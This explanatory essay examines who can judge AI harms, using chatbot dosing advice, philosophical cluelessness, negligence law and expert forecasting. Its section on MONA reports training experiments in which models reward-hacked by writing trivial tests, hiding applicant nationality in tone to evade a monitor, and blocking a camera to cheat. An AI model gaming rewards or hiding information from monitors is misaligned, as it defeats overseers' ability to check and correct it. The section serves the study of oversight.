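# Who Can Evaluate the Harms of AI Systems: Lay Users, Specialists, Institutions and External Auditors

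## What evaluating a harm involves, and who does it

An AI system harms people when it damages their interests or contributes to the damage, whether or not anyone intended it. The harm may be to health, money, safety or privacy, and the person harmed need not be the one using the system. Evaluating a harm means finding out whether it has happened or may happen, and judging how much it matters. Users do this when they complain about a bad answer, and doctors do it when researchers ask them to grade a chatbot's advice. Ethics boards and government institutes evaluate harms as part of their duties, and outside auditors have begun to do so inside the companies that build the systems.

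Who can do this well has become a practical question. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) cites a 2025 count of over 700 million weekly users for ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. People routinely ask it health questions. In September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. What such an auditor or evaluator should be able to see and judge is much less settled than the pledge suggests.

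### Noticing, predicting and weighing

Evaluating a harm involves three tasks: noticing that something went wrong, predicting what will follow, and weighing how bad that would be. Someone can be good at one of these and bad at another.

A hypothetical patient has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can let clots form in the heart, and takes the blood thinner apixaban, 5 mg twice a day, to prevent a stroke. He has been bruising easily. He asks a chatbot about it, and the chatbot tells him to halve the dose.

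The patient can say whether the advice was clear and whether it answered his question. He may even report that it worked, since the bruises fade, but he can't feel a clot that has not formed yet. *Conversational artificial intelligence compared with orthodontic reference standards for orthodontic information*, a review of chatbots in dentistry, describes answers that were easy to read but not necessarily clinically adequate. It lists missing warnings and oversimplified or overconfident claims as ways such answers could do harm. A patient would struggle to notice a missing warning, because he would already have to know what it should have been.

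A pharmacist can go further by checking whether the patient is 80 or older, weighs 60 kg or less, and has a serum creatinine (a blood measure of kidney function) of 1.5 mg/dL or higher. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2025) explain in *Apixaban outcomes in atrial fibrillation patients with a single-dose reduction criterion* that the approved dose drops to 2.5 mg twice a day for patients who meet at least two of these criteria and stays at 5 mg twice a day for everyone else. So the same sentence from the chatbot is correct for a man of 82 who weighs 55 kg, whose doctor made the mistake, and wrong for a heavier man of 70 with healthy kidneys.

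Even the pharmacist's prediction is only a probability, and the evidence behind it is mixed. Some earlier studies linked an unjustified half dose of apixaban to up to a five-fold increase in strokes. Lee and colleagues followed 1,944 Korean patients who met exactly one of the three criteria and found no significant difference after about a year. There were eight strokes or other travelling clots on the full dose and seven on the half dose. With so few events, the study could easily have missed a real effect. A meta-analysis of this whole class of blood thinners, *Off-Label Underdosing or Overdosing of Non-vitamin K Antagonist Oral Anticoagulants*, linked underdosing to a 9% increase in strokes and travelling clots and a 29% increase in deaths, with no significant difference in major bleeding.

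In the Korean study, patients on the full dose had 0.9 strokes or clots per 100 patients per year. As a crude estimate, a 9% increase on the half dose would mean about one extra event a year for every 1,200 patients. Neither a patient nor a pharmacist with a few hundred customers would notice this. Someone with many patients' records might, but doctors tend to give the lower dose to people who are already older and sicker, so some of the extra deaths may have nothing to do with the dose. Chatbots are also not the only source of the error. In an American registry that *The Importance of Appropriate Dosing of Nonvitamin K Antagonist Oral Anticoagulants* summarises, 9.4% of patients were on too low a dose, and their rate of hospital admission for heart and circulation problems was about a quarter higher. An evaluator therefore has to separate what the chatbot added from the underdosing that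 happens anyway.

Finding out whether bad advice is a pattern or a one-off requires chat logs, which companies hold. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella obtained logs by paying 1,252 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their full histories, which contained 15,555 conversations about health. They used an AI model as a judge, and it rated about one in five of these conversations high-risk. One of the two researchers then read 128 of the high-risk conversations and found harmful treatment advice in a quarter of them, a category that includes dosage guidance for prescription-grade drugs without safeguards. But they never learned what happened to any of the users. Neither the hospital that treats a stroke nor the company that holds the chat has both records. For medicines, regulators close this gap with pharmacovigilance, the mandatory monitoring of drugs after approval, and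 Roy Chowdhury and Garimella point out that nothing comparable exists for chatbot health advice.

The remaining step is weighing the harms, and here the patient has a say again. Suppose the half dose did spare him some bleeding in exchange for a slightly higher chance of a stroke (the pooled studies don't show that it would). Pharmacology can't determine whether that is a bad trade, because a man who has watched a relative bleed to death may judge it differently from one who dreads losing his speech. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025), a study of medical advice from AI systems, lists patients' preferences and their tolerance for uncertainty among the things that determine what good care is. But the patient needs the pharmacist's prediction first, because without it he would be weighing the wrong things.

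### Four kinds of judge

Lay evaluators are people who judge an AI system without professional training in the field concerned, usually because they use it. They experience its effects directly and know facts about themselves that nobody else in the process knows, though they may not know which of those facts matter. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) tested how much it helps for users to disclose such facts. They asked regular chatbot users which personal details they would be likely to mention when seeking advice, and asked health and finance professionals which details were most relevant to safety. They then included up to five of these details in questions to three leading AI models. Neither list fully closed the gap between how safe an answer looked on its own and how safe it looked to a judge who had the user's whole profile.

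Specialists have causal knowledge. The pharmacist knows what a blood thinner does. A specialist in testing AI systems knows, for example, that a model's medical recommendations can get worse when somebody rewords the case without changing anything clinically important, which Wu and colleagues found for every model they tested. But specialists usually see a transcript rather than the patient, and often they or their colleagues produced it. In *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT in delivering patient instructions for medications*, pharmacy interns and experts graded the chatbot on correctness, completeness, potential harm and the effect on whether patients would keep taking their medicine. The study covered only three drugs, and the questions came from experts, who may not ask what a worried patient would ask. Specialists also disagree with one another, sometimes a lot.

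An institutional reviewer is a standing body with a mandate and a procedure, such as a university ethics board or the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Its members may know no more than other specialists, but it is their job to ask questions, and some mandates let them hold up a project until they get an answer. An ethics board approved Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's study, which collected some of the most private things people type.

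Professional auditors come from outside a company and work with its confidential material, which can include internal test results, minutes of safety decisions and interviews with staff. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outsiders need such material because public documents rarely give the exact conditions of a test or show whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. Auditors' dependence on the company for access weakens their position. Developers can currently exert heavy influence over when an assessment that uses confidential material takes place, what it covers and what gets published.

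One person can fill several of these roles. A pharmacist who asks a chatbot about her own migraine is a lay user with unusually good causal knowledge.

### Remote effects

Some consequences affect people other than the user, appear much later, or arise only from many uses together. Every kind of evaluator finds these effects hard to judge, for different reasons.

In one of the donated conversations, ChatGPT advised a parent against tuberculosis screening for an infant who had been exposed to the disease. The infant never used the system and can't complain about it. The parent could complain, but may well have been relieved by the advice. Asking on someone else's behalf is not so rare. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that 11% of women's health conversations in Nigeria, and 9% in Pakistan, concerned a dependant.

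A delayed harm is hard for the person affected to notice. In a quarter of the high-risk conversations that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella read closely, ChatGPT endorsed unhealthy behaviour or encouraged the user to rely on it instead of professional help. Each of those exchanges may have comforted the user at the time. Any harm would come from the months that a depressed person goes without treatment, which a rater grading a single answer cannot see. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that fixed tests of a model's outputs cannot capture harms that emerge through sustained use.

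Other harms appear only in aggregate. A single question to a chatbot uses too little electricity to hurt anybody, but training a model and serving hundreds of millions of people can emit enough carbon to do harm, and users cannot add up those emissions. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 186 reports that developers issued with new models and 248 sources that appeared after release, most of them from third parties. Outside researchers did broader and more rigorous work than developers on bias and harmful content. Only developers could report authoritatively on infrastructure and costs, and their reporting on environmental impact was sparse and declining. The survey covered only properties that researchers can study before a model is deployed, so it left out effects on trust, inequality and employment, which depend on how people use the system.

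### Evaluation, verification and audit

In ordinary speech all of these people are evaluating AI, but specialists use the word more narrowly. Brundage and colleagues distinguish three activities. Evaluation is any activity that measures or characterises the properties of an AI system or of the organisation that runs it. Verification is checking whether a specific claim is true. An audit is a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give others assurance that its statements are accurate, that it meets the relevant standards, or both.

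In the blood-thinner case, someone who asks the chatbot a thousand dosage questions and counts how often it tells the patient to ask the prescriber first is doing an evaluation. If the company then announces that its chatbot never advises changing a prescribed dose, checking that statement is verification. A thousand questions won't be enough for this, because the safeguard might be switched off in some countries or in a cheaper version of the product. An auditor would want to know that too, and would also ask who decided the safeguard was good enough, what the company's own tests found, and what happened to the last twenty complaints.

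Brundage and colleagues write about audits of frontier systems, which are general-purpose AI systems at or near the current limit of capability. They propose a four-step scale, called AI Assurance Levels, for how much confidence such an audit can give. The phrase "auditor or evaluator" in the September pledge allows for much less than such an audit, because a company could satisfy it by having an outsider run tests on a finished model without reading any of the company's files.

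### The missing right answer

Testing how well an evaluator judges harm is hard because there is often nothing to compare the judgements with. One reason, as the blood thinner example showed, is that the harm depends on facts that are not in the text. When Kempermann and colleagues had an AI model score advice on health and money from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), the same answers fell from about 5 to about 3 once the scoring model had the profile of a highly vulnerable user. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella did the same with real conversations, using what each person had told ChatGPT earlier. About one in four of the conversations that had looked low-risk turned out to be high-risk for the person asking. Two raters could therefore score the same answer differently and both be reading it correctly, if they know different things about the user.

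Harms by omission make evaluation harder, because the evaluator has to compare the advice with everything the system might have said instead. In tests by Wu and colleagues, omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors, and doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of the cases.

Researchers therefore use substitutes, the most convincing of which is to wait and see what happens. This takes years when the harm is slow and requires thousands of patients when it is rare. A single outcome is weak evidence, because a man who has a stroke on half a dose might also have had one on the full dose.

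Studies of chatbots more often use the consensus of specialists. Wu and colleagues started from 100 real cases in which a doctor had written to a specialist for advice, and listed 4,249 things a doctor might do in response. A panel of 29 physicians gave 12,747 ratings, three for each option, on a scale that combines the appropriateness of the action with the World Health Organization's definitions of harm severity. On the actions that the panel classed as appropriate or inappropriate, the ratings were within two points of each other 95.5% of the time. This is good agreement by a fairly forgiving measure, and it makes the ratings usable as an answer key. But the key reflects what these physicians believe, so it would include any mistake common to the profession.

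Where even a consensus is missing, researchers fall back on inter-rater reliability, which is how far different people who judge the same item give the same rating. Raw agreement flatters the raters, because they will sometimes match by luck. A common correction, Cohen's kappa, is

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the agreement observed and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella used it to check their software's labels for the topic of 100 messages against a human's. The two agreed on 82%, chance alone would have produced about 17%, and so κ = (0.82 − 0.17) / (1 − 0.17), or 0.78, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no better than luck. Topics are easier to agree on than harms, of course. And agreement is not accuracy: two pharmacists who both lack the patient's kidney results may agree perfectly and both be wrong. Low agreement is just as hard to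 read, because the raters may have made the same prediction and cared differently about the result.

Both studies that rescored advice for particular users had an AI model do the scoring, which is inexpensive and consistent, but someone still has to check the model's judgments. Kempermann and colleagues acknowledge that they did not formally validate their scores against human ratings, partly because clinicians and financial advisers would have needed extensive training to rate reliably. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella did a partial check, in which one of them read 400 conversations and identified a concrete fault in each of the 128 that the model had flagged as high-risk. This gives some reassurance about false alarms, but none about dangerous answers the model failed to flag.

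## Whether judging an action requires foreseeing its remote effects

A rater who scores a chatbot's answer will never see most of its results. A simple argument against letting laypeople judge such harms is that an action is as harmful as its consequences, including the late and distant ones, so anyone who cannot foresee them does not know how harmful the action is. On this argument, laypeople should leave the judging to specialists because they rarely foresee the remote effects of an AI system.

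The first premise comes from consequentialism, the view that an act is right or wrong only because of how good its consequences are compared with those of the alternatives. Rejecting consequentialism doesn't defeat the argument, because any plausible moral theory gives consequences some weight, as Greaves points out in *Cluelessness* (2016). Even someone who thinks lying is wrong in itself has to know what a lie led to before saying how much harm it did.

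The conclusion about specialists is weaker because it follows only if they can foresee the remote effects. If they can't either, the same reasoning implies that nobody can judge any action.

### Ignorance of the distant future

Lenman (2000) argues in *Consequentialism and cluelessness* that nobody can foresee an action's remote effects. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”*, his argument starts from actions that affect which people come to exist. Many of the most important actions do this, and a great many trivial ones contribute to it. Their effects keep spreading in ways that nobody can trace, and the foreseeable part is tiny by comparison. Lenman concludes that consequentialism is not an adequate moral theory because it can't guide people, as such a theory must.

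Greaves describes someone who pauses on the way home to help an old woman across the road. This changes both their journeys by a few seconds, which slightly delays other people, some of whom will conceive a child that day. The delay changes which sperm fertilises the egg, so a different child is born, and everything that child and its descendants do follows from the pause.

The philosophers G. E. Moore and J. J. C. Smart suggested that effects die away with time, like ripples on a pond, but the example of the child shows that they can grow. The good and bad effects don't cancel out either. If each effect is equally likely to add or subtract one unit of value, the typical size of the total grows with the square root of the number of effects, from about 8 units after 100 effects to about 80 after 10,000. Greaves therefore accepts that nobody is ever justified in being much more than 50% confident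 that one act will turn out better than another.

### What makes an act wrong, and how to decide

Consequentialists can reply that a theory may state what makes an act wrong without telling anyone how to decide. The best move in chess is one that holds up against every possible answer. Players can't calculate that far, so they follow rules of thumb and look a few moves ahead, but winning still matters. A reply to Lenman on the Effective Altruism Forum, also called *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, argues similarly that the question of what matters in ethics comes before the question of whether anyone can reliably track it. Dorsey (2012), in *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness*, compares Lenman's argument with scepticism about the external world, and holds that it should trouble consequentialists no more than scepticism troubles people who believe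 the world is real.

This defends the premise that remote harms count, but the rater can't use it to judge an action. He can use expected value instead, multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability on the evidence available at the time and adding up the results. Greaves calls an act subjectively better than another if its expected value is higher, and objectively better if its actual consequences are better. Suppose a doctor prescribes the correct dose of a drug and the patient then bleeds to death. Prescribing nothing may have been objectively better, but prescribing the drug was the subjectively better choice.

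Many distant effects cancel out in this calculation. Helping the old woman might lead to the birth of a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, but walking past her might just as plausibly do so. Someone with no reason to favour either story should give them equal probability, so they don't affect the difference in expected value. Greaves calls these "simple cases".

Lenman objects that this reasoning relies on the principle of indifference, which says to give possibilities equal probability when there is no more evidence for one than for another. Without restrictions, the rule contradicts itself. If we know only that a book's cover has a single colour, the probability that it is red is one half when the options are red and not red, but one tenth when the options are ten colours including red. Greaves answers that some restricted version must be sound because researchers need a starting assumption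 like this to draw conclusions from medical trials, even though nobody has worked out exactly what that version is.

Complex cases are harder because people have some reasons to expect an act's remote effects to be much better than the alternative's, other reasons to expect them to be much worse, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other. Greaves's main example is a charity that gives out bednets against malaria. Charity evaluators count the deaths of young children that the nets prevent, but not the effects on population size, which may well be larger and could be good or bad. A free medical chatbot raises a similar question. It might bring people to a doctor sooner or get them out of the habit of going, and there is no reason to assume these effects are equal.

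*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, a reply to Greaves, rejects her distinction between simple and complex cases and argues that cluelessness is a worse problem than she claims. Greaves notes that choosing a job or a degree has the same structure as the complex cases, and most people make these choices without feeling paralysed.

### When a specialist's foresight changes the choice

Suppose someone has to choose between two actions. Action A has an expected immediate harm of $200 and a probability p of causing a $1,000,000 loss some years later. Action B has an expected harm of $600 and causes no later loss. The expected harm of A is 200 + 1,000,000p dollars, so A is better if

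200 + 1,000,000p < 600, which means p < 0.0004

or 1 in 2,500.

A person who looks only at the immediate harm picks A. A specialist helps this person only if the specialist can tell whether p is above or below 1 in 2,500. Showing that p is 1 in 100, when everybody in the field thought it was 1 in 1,000, corrects a tenfold error, but the right choice is still B because both estimates are above 1 in 2,500.

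Suppose p is either 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 1,000, and the two seem equally likely. A's expected harm is then either $300 or $1,200, which averages $750, so without advice the better choice is B, at $600. If the specialist can tell which probability is correct, one would choose A at the lower probability and B at the higher. The average harm would then be $450, so his advice is worth up to $150 per decision.

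But to be 95% confident from his own cases that the chance of a loss in each is below 1 in 2,500, he would need about 7,500 cases without a loss. So he has to rely on pooled records or an understanding of what would cause the loss. The accuracy of such forecasts is an empirical question.

The example also shows how Greaves's two kinds of case bear on judging harm. Suppose B might also lead to a million-dollar loss, with probability q. A is now better if p − q is below 0.0004, so only the difference between the two risks matters. In a simple case there is no reason to think p is larger than q, and A is better by $400 even if both risks are enormous. In a complex case there are serious reasons to think p is larger and serious reasons to think q is, so an honest estimate of p − q may have to be a range that includes 0.0004.

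Greaves considers three rules for what a person in that position may do, none of which singles out one action to take. A liberal rule permits both actions, because neither is worse than the other across the whole range. A restrictive rule permits neither, because each is worse in some part of the range. Under a supervaluational rule, there is no fact about whether either action is permissible, and Greaves finds that this comes closest to explaining why such choices feel uncomfortable.

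People who know p exactly still have to weigh the harms. If losing $1,000,000 would ruin someone, he may reasonably count the loss as twice as bad as the dollar figure suggests, which lowers his threshold to 1 in 5,000.

### Reasonable foreseeability in law

In the common law of negligence, courts generally make defendants pay only for the kinds of harm that a reasonable person in their position would have foreseen.

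Two cases about one fire illustrate this. In 1951 the ship *Wagon Mound* spilled furnace oil into Sydney Harbour. Sparks from welding at a nearby wharf ignited the oil, and the fire damaged the wharf and two ships moored there. The wharf's owner sued, and in 1961 the Privy Council in London, then a final court of appeal for Australia, ruled against it, based on a finding that the people in charge of the *Wagon Mound* could not reasonably have known that the oil would burn on water. The owners of the damaged ships brought their own case with different evidence, and in 1966 the Privy Council decided that a competent ship's engineer would have recognised a small but real risk of fire. Since stopping the spill would have cost nothing, it was negligent to ignore even a small risk. In the worked example, if B costs no more than A, any p above zero is reason enough to choose B.

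The defendant need not have been able to foresee the exact chain of events. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen left a paraffin lamp by an open manhole, and it fell in and exploded, badly burning a boy. The House of Lords held that it was enough that burns from a lamp were foreseeable, even if an explosion wasn't. An AI company would be in an equivalent position if it knew that its chatbot sometimes gives wrong doses but couldn't say which patient it would harm or how.

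Judges expect the person who acts to foresee what someone in that trade ought to know could happen. The judges don't need to have foreseen the harm themselves, because they hear the case after it has happened.

### Ways of judging with less foresight

Evaluators who judge an action after its outcome can observe its effects instead of forecasting them, and researchers have tried this with people who rate AI advice. But in the worked example, if p is 1 in 1,000, A is the wrong choice yet will look right 999 times out of 1,000. People who know how something turned out also tend to overestimate how predictable it was. And a judgement made after the harm comes too late to help the first victims.

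A judge can also compare the act with a rule. The patient on the blood thinner could have applied the rule "Don't change a prescribed dose without asking the prescriber" to the chatbot's advice without knowing any pharmacology. Some people hold that certain rules, such as those against deception, must be followed whatever the consequences. Consequentialists can use rules too. Burch-Brown (2014), in *Clues for consequentialists*, argues on statistical grounds that certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences, and that this justifies recommending them even though nobody can trace most of the consequences of a single act.

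Whoever writes the rule, though, must foresee the harm or learn of it from earlier accidents. A rule about doses doesn't help with a harm that nobody has thought of, and rules can also cause harm. Under the dose rule, the 82-year-old whose doctor had prescribed too much would keep taking the wrong dose until he could reach her.

The third approach is to choose actions that people can undo. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma: early in a technology's life, people can change it cheaply but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, businesses and habits have formed around it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge recommended decisions whose mistakes people can discover quickly and correct at little cost, because he did not expect better forecasting to solve the dilemma.

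If somebody monitors A and can stop it early enough to avert three-quarters of the expected loss, the expected harm falls to 200 + 250,000p, and A is better as long as p is below 1 in 625. The decision-maker can then be wrong about p by a much wider margin and still choose correctly. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers is in roughly this position, because it can withdraw the chatbot quickly. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, can't recall the copies people have downloaded. Even when a decision can be reversed, someone has to recognise the early signs that it is going wrong.

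### Choosing between experts who disagree

When none of this is enough, a layperson has to rely on a specialist's prediction, but one specialist may tell him that p is 1 in 10,000 and another that it is 1 in 1,000. He needs specialists because he can't check their reasoning himself. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) thinks that he can sometimes still have good grounds for trusting one more than the other.

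Goldman lists five kinds of evidence: the arguments the experts give, how many other experts agree with each, what third parties (including the institutions that award credentials) think of their competence, their interests and biases, and their track records.

The experts' arguments are of limited use to a novice, because many of the statements in them are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that a novice cannot know whether they are true. The novice can still watch how the debate goes. If one expert has a rebuttal for every piece of evidence her opponent offers, and the opponent never manages to rebut hers, that is some indication that she knows more, even if the novice cannot tell whether the rebuttals are right. Goldman calls this indirect justification. He warns that a quick and polished performance is a poor guide, since people can be coached for it. A sceptic might add that telling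 a real rebuttal from an empty one already takes some expertise.

The number of people who hold an opinion can mislead too. If a hundred followers believe whatever their guru says, their agreement adds no support to his opinion. The same is true of a rumour heard from four people who all got it from the same source. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, agrees that siding with the larger group of experts is often a bad idea, but disputes the general principle about non-independent opinions on which Goldman bases his argument. Many specialists on AI harms may be relying on the same few published tests, in which case their consensus is weaker evidence than it seems.

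An outsider can more easily check an expert's interests, such as whether the company that makes the chatbot pays the expert who calls it safe. Track records would be better still, because anyone may later be able to check a prediction that only an expert could assess when she made it. But track records accumulate very slowly for rare harms. If the layperson follows 100 cases of action A and none ends in a loss, that result was 99% likely if p is 1 in 10,000 and 90% likely if p is 1 in 1,000, so it favours the more optimistic expert by odds of only about 1.1 to 1.

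### Who counts as an expert

Goldman's novice knows who the candidate experts are. With a new technology, that may be unclear, because the people with credentials are not always the ones who know what will happen. Collins and Evans (2002), in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, ask whether technical decisions that affect the public should go through the widest possible democratic process or rest on the best expert advice. Sociologists of science had already shown that people without credentials sometimes have relevant knowledge, but they had not shown where to stop counting people as experts. Collins and Evans complain of a tendency to dissolve the boundary between experts and the public altogether.

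They sort people by what they can do, whether or not they hold a certificate. Someone with contributory expertise knows enough to contribute to the work of a field, while someone with interactional expertise can follow the field and talk sensibly with the people in it but can't do the work.

Collins and Evans re-examine Brian Wynne's study of sheep farmers in Cumbria, in northern England. After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, radioactive caesium fell on the hills, and the government restricted the sale of sheep. Its scientists at first expected the restrictions to last three weeks, but in some places they lasted for decades. The scientists understood caesium but had assumed the wrong kind of soil, and they paid little attention to farmers who knew how the sheep grazed and how the land varied from hill to hill. On Collins and Evans's account, the farmers had contributory expertise that the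 scientists lacked, so the mistake was to treat them as laypeople. That doesn't mean a shopper in London should have had a say in estimating how long the caesium would last. Their approach can therefore support either more or less public involvement, depending on the case.

Jasanoff (2003), in *Breaking the Waves in Science Studies*, objected that the public takes part in such decisions for other reasons, such as holding experts to account and challenging how they frame the question. This matters for AI because someone has to decide which harms to look for before anyone estimates their probability. As in the Cumbrian case, local experience may also improve predictions. A nurse who has spent a year correcting an AI system's summaries of her patients may be better at predicting its next mistake than the engineers who built it.

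### Approval in advance: MONA

Much of this also applies to training an AI system, because developers must decide whether to reward it based on the outcomes of its actions or on a judge's assessment of them beforehand. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose a method of the second kind in *MONA*, which stands for myopic (short-sighted) optimization with non-myopic (far-sighted) approval.

In reinforcement learning, a system tries things and the training process strengthens whatever earned a high reward. Ordinarily the training gives each step credit for the rewards that come later, so at step i the system learns to choose the action that maximises

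r_i + E[r_(i+1) + r_(i+2) + …]

where r is the reward at each step and E stands for the expected value (a discount may shrink the later terms). This is how a system learns to plan. It is also how it can learn a multi-step reward hack, which is a strategy that earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want and that works only because two or more steps fit together. The designers may never notice, because each step can look innocent.

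MONA changes what counts. The system takes a step, and the overseer, who may be a person or another AI model, gives it a reward for whatever the step achieves immediately. The overseer also estimates how much the step improves the prospects for the rest of the task, without seeing what actually happens next, and adds this estimate as an approval reward. The training then adjusts the system's behaviour at that step using only the sum

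r_I + r_A

of the immediate reward and the approval. No credit flows back from later steps. The system can still learn to act for the long term, but only in ways that looked promising to the overseer, and it gains nothing in training from preparing a trick that pays off later.

Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in three artificial settings. In the first, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code that had to pass them. The overseer checked that the tests were correct but not that they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write very easy tests, such as tests that all had the same answer, and then poor code that passed them. When trained with MONA, the model earned a lower measured reward, but its code did better on tests it had never seen.

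In the second setting, the same model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decide on the loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the correct answer perfectly, while the sign of the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model stopped mentioning nationality and encoded it in the tone instead. It described the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, then used the tone to decide. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, this model's performance collapsed, while the MONA model's performance hardly changed.

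The third setting was a small grid where an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole in view of a camera. An agent that blocked the camera could push in a second box and score twice. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) analysed data that the DeepMind team had released and reports that the ordinary agent cheated in 91.5% of runs. The MONA agent never cheated and did the task as intended in 99.9% of runs.

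The overseer in these experiments did not need to recognise the cheating or have perfect foresight. When Farquhar and colleagues added random errors to the approval in the grid experiment, the agent did worse, but they could still get good behaviour without cheating by letting it plan a few steps ahead. The overseer's approval must not depend on outcomes, however. In the loan experiment, the researchers tried basing approval on what a fixed copy of the decision-maker did with the rewritten application. The model again learned to convey nationality without the monitor detecting it, because the copy responded to the application's tone.

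This leaves the overseer with a good deal to predict. In the strictest version, he approves a step only if it would help him finish the task himself. Farquhar and colleagues expect that he will often do better to estimate how useful the step would be if the AI continued from there, which is easier than making the whole plan. He could also delegate the prediction to a research team or a prediction market, where people bet on outcomes, but then he has Goldman's problem. Traders might notice the hidden nationality, correctly predict a high reward, and never mention that the reward would come from cheating.

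The overseer's limited judgment also limits what the AI can do. In 2016 AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that top players took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it. MONA also does not prevent a single harmful step that the overseer likes, such as a flattering answer, so he has to keep the steps small enough to evaluate accurately. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend the method for early 2025 systems because they considered them too weak to justify the loss of performance.

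In their experiments the approval came from a calculation or from a fixed AI model with clear instructions. Heath replaced the exact approval on the grid with a simple model trained to predict which actions were intended and which were cheating. In the best run the agent never cheated, but it did the task properly only 11.9% of the time. His training runs were hundreds of times shorter than the originals, and he ran most of them only once, so the agent may have avoided cheating only because it had learned very little.

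A remote harm that the overseer doesn't know about is still a danger under MONA. Suppose he must approve either action A or action B from the worked example and is unaware of the million-dollar loss. He sees $200 of harm from A and $600 from B, so he approves A, and the training teaches the AI to choose A every time.

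## Forecasts and surveys of AI harms by experts and the public

Experts can help people avoid remote harms only if they predict those harms accurately. Researchers can check the accuracy of predictions by asking for the probability of a clearly defined event and waiting to see whether it happens. Few opinions about AI harms take this form, but many forecasts about AI itself do, and researchers can use those forecasts to compare experts with other people.

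### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced in 1950. For an event that either happens or doesn't, it is

(f − o)²

where f is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If the event happens, a forecaster who gave it 10% scores (0.1 − 1)², or 0.81, and one who gave it 40% scores 0.36. If it doesn't happen, they score 0.01 and 0.16. Someone who says 50% every time always scores 0.25. A single good score may be luck, so researchers average over many questions.

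Forecasters do best, on average, by saying what they really believe. If the true probability is p, the expected score for a forecast of f is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

which is lowest when f equals p. But for rare events the penalty for being wrong, (f − p)², almost vanishes. In the earlier choice between actions A and B, A was better only if the chance of a million-dollar loss was below 1 in 2,500. An expert who says 1 in 1,000 when the truth is 1 in 10,000 leads people to the wrong choice, yet her mistake adds less than a millionth of a point to her expected score. A good average Brier score is therefore weak evidence that someone can predict rare disasters.

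### Tetlock's political experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting more than 80,000 probability forecasts from 284 people who made their living commenting or advising on politics and economics. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that their forecasts were on average about as accurate as giving every outcome the same probability, and less accurate than simple rules that extrapolate from the recent past. The forecasters were also hardly more accurate in their own field than well-read people from other fields.

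The experts clearly beat a group of undergraduates who had read only short briefings. Some knowledge seems to help a lot and further knowledge to add little. How the experts thought mattered more than how much extra they knew. Those who drew on many ideas and readily changed their minds did better than those who explained everything with one big theory, and the experts whom journalists quoted most tended to do worse.

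In later forecasting tournaments, Tetlock and his colleagues found that some amateurs kept outperforming the rest year after year. They called these people superforecasters.

### AI experts, superforecasters and the public

The Forecasting Research Institute, with which Tetlock is affiliated, has compared superforecasters with experts on threats to humanity. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes how 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months in 2022 making forecasts about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. They deliberated in four stages and had incentives to be accurate and to write explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

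The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions, out of 172, whose outcomes were known by 2025. Both groups underestimated AI progress. Three of the outcomes were scores on benchmarks (standard tests for AI models), and one was a gold medal-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

| What happened | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
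|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If these had been four separate yes-or-no forecasts, the average Brier score would be about 0.82 for the superforecasters and 0.58 for the experts, both much worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. But the four questions are about the same fast-moving trend, so they are not independent tests, and the comparison mostly reflects one mistake that nearly everybody made.

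The experts forecast AI progress more accurately than the superforecasters, but it isn't clear that they understood the technology better. On green technology, both groups were too optimistic, and the experts were further off. The median expert expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and the median superforecaster expected $4.50, while the actual cost was $7.50. Experts may expect fast progress in their own field, which happened to be right for AI.

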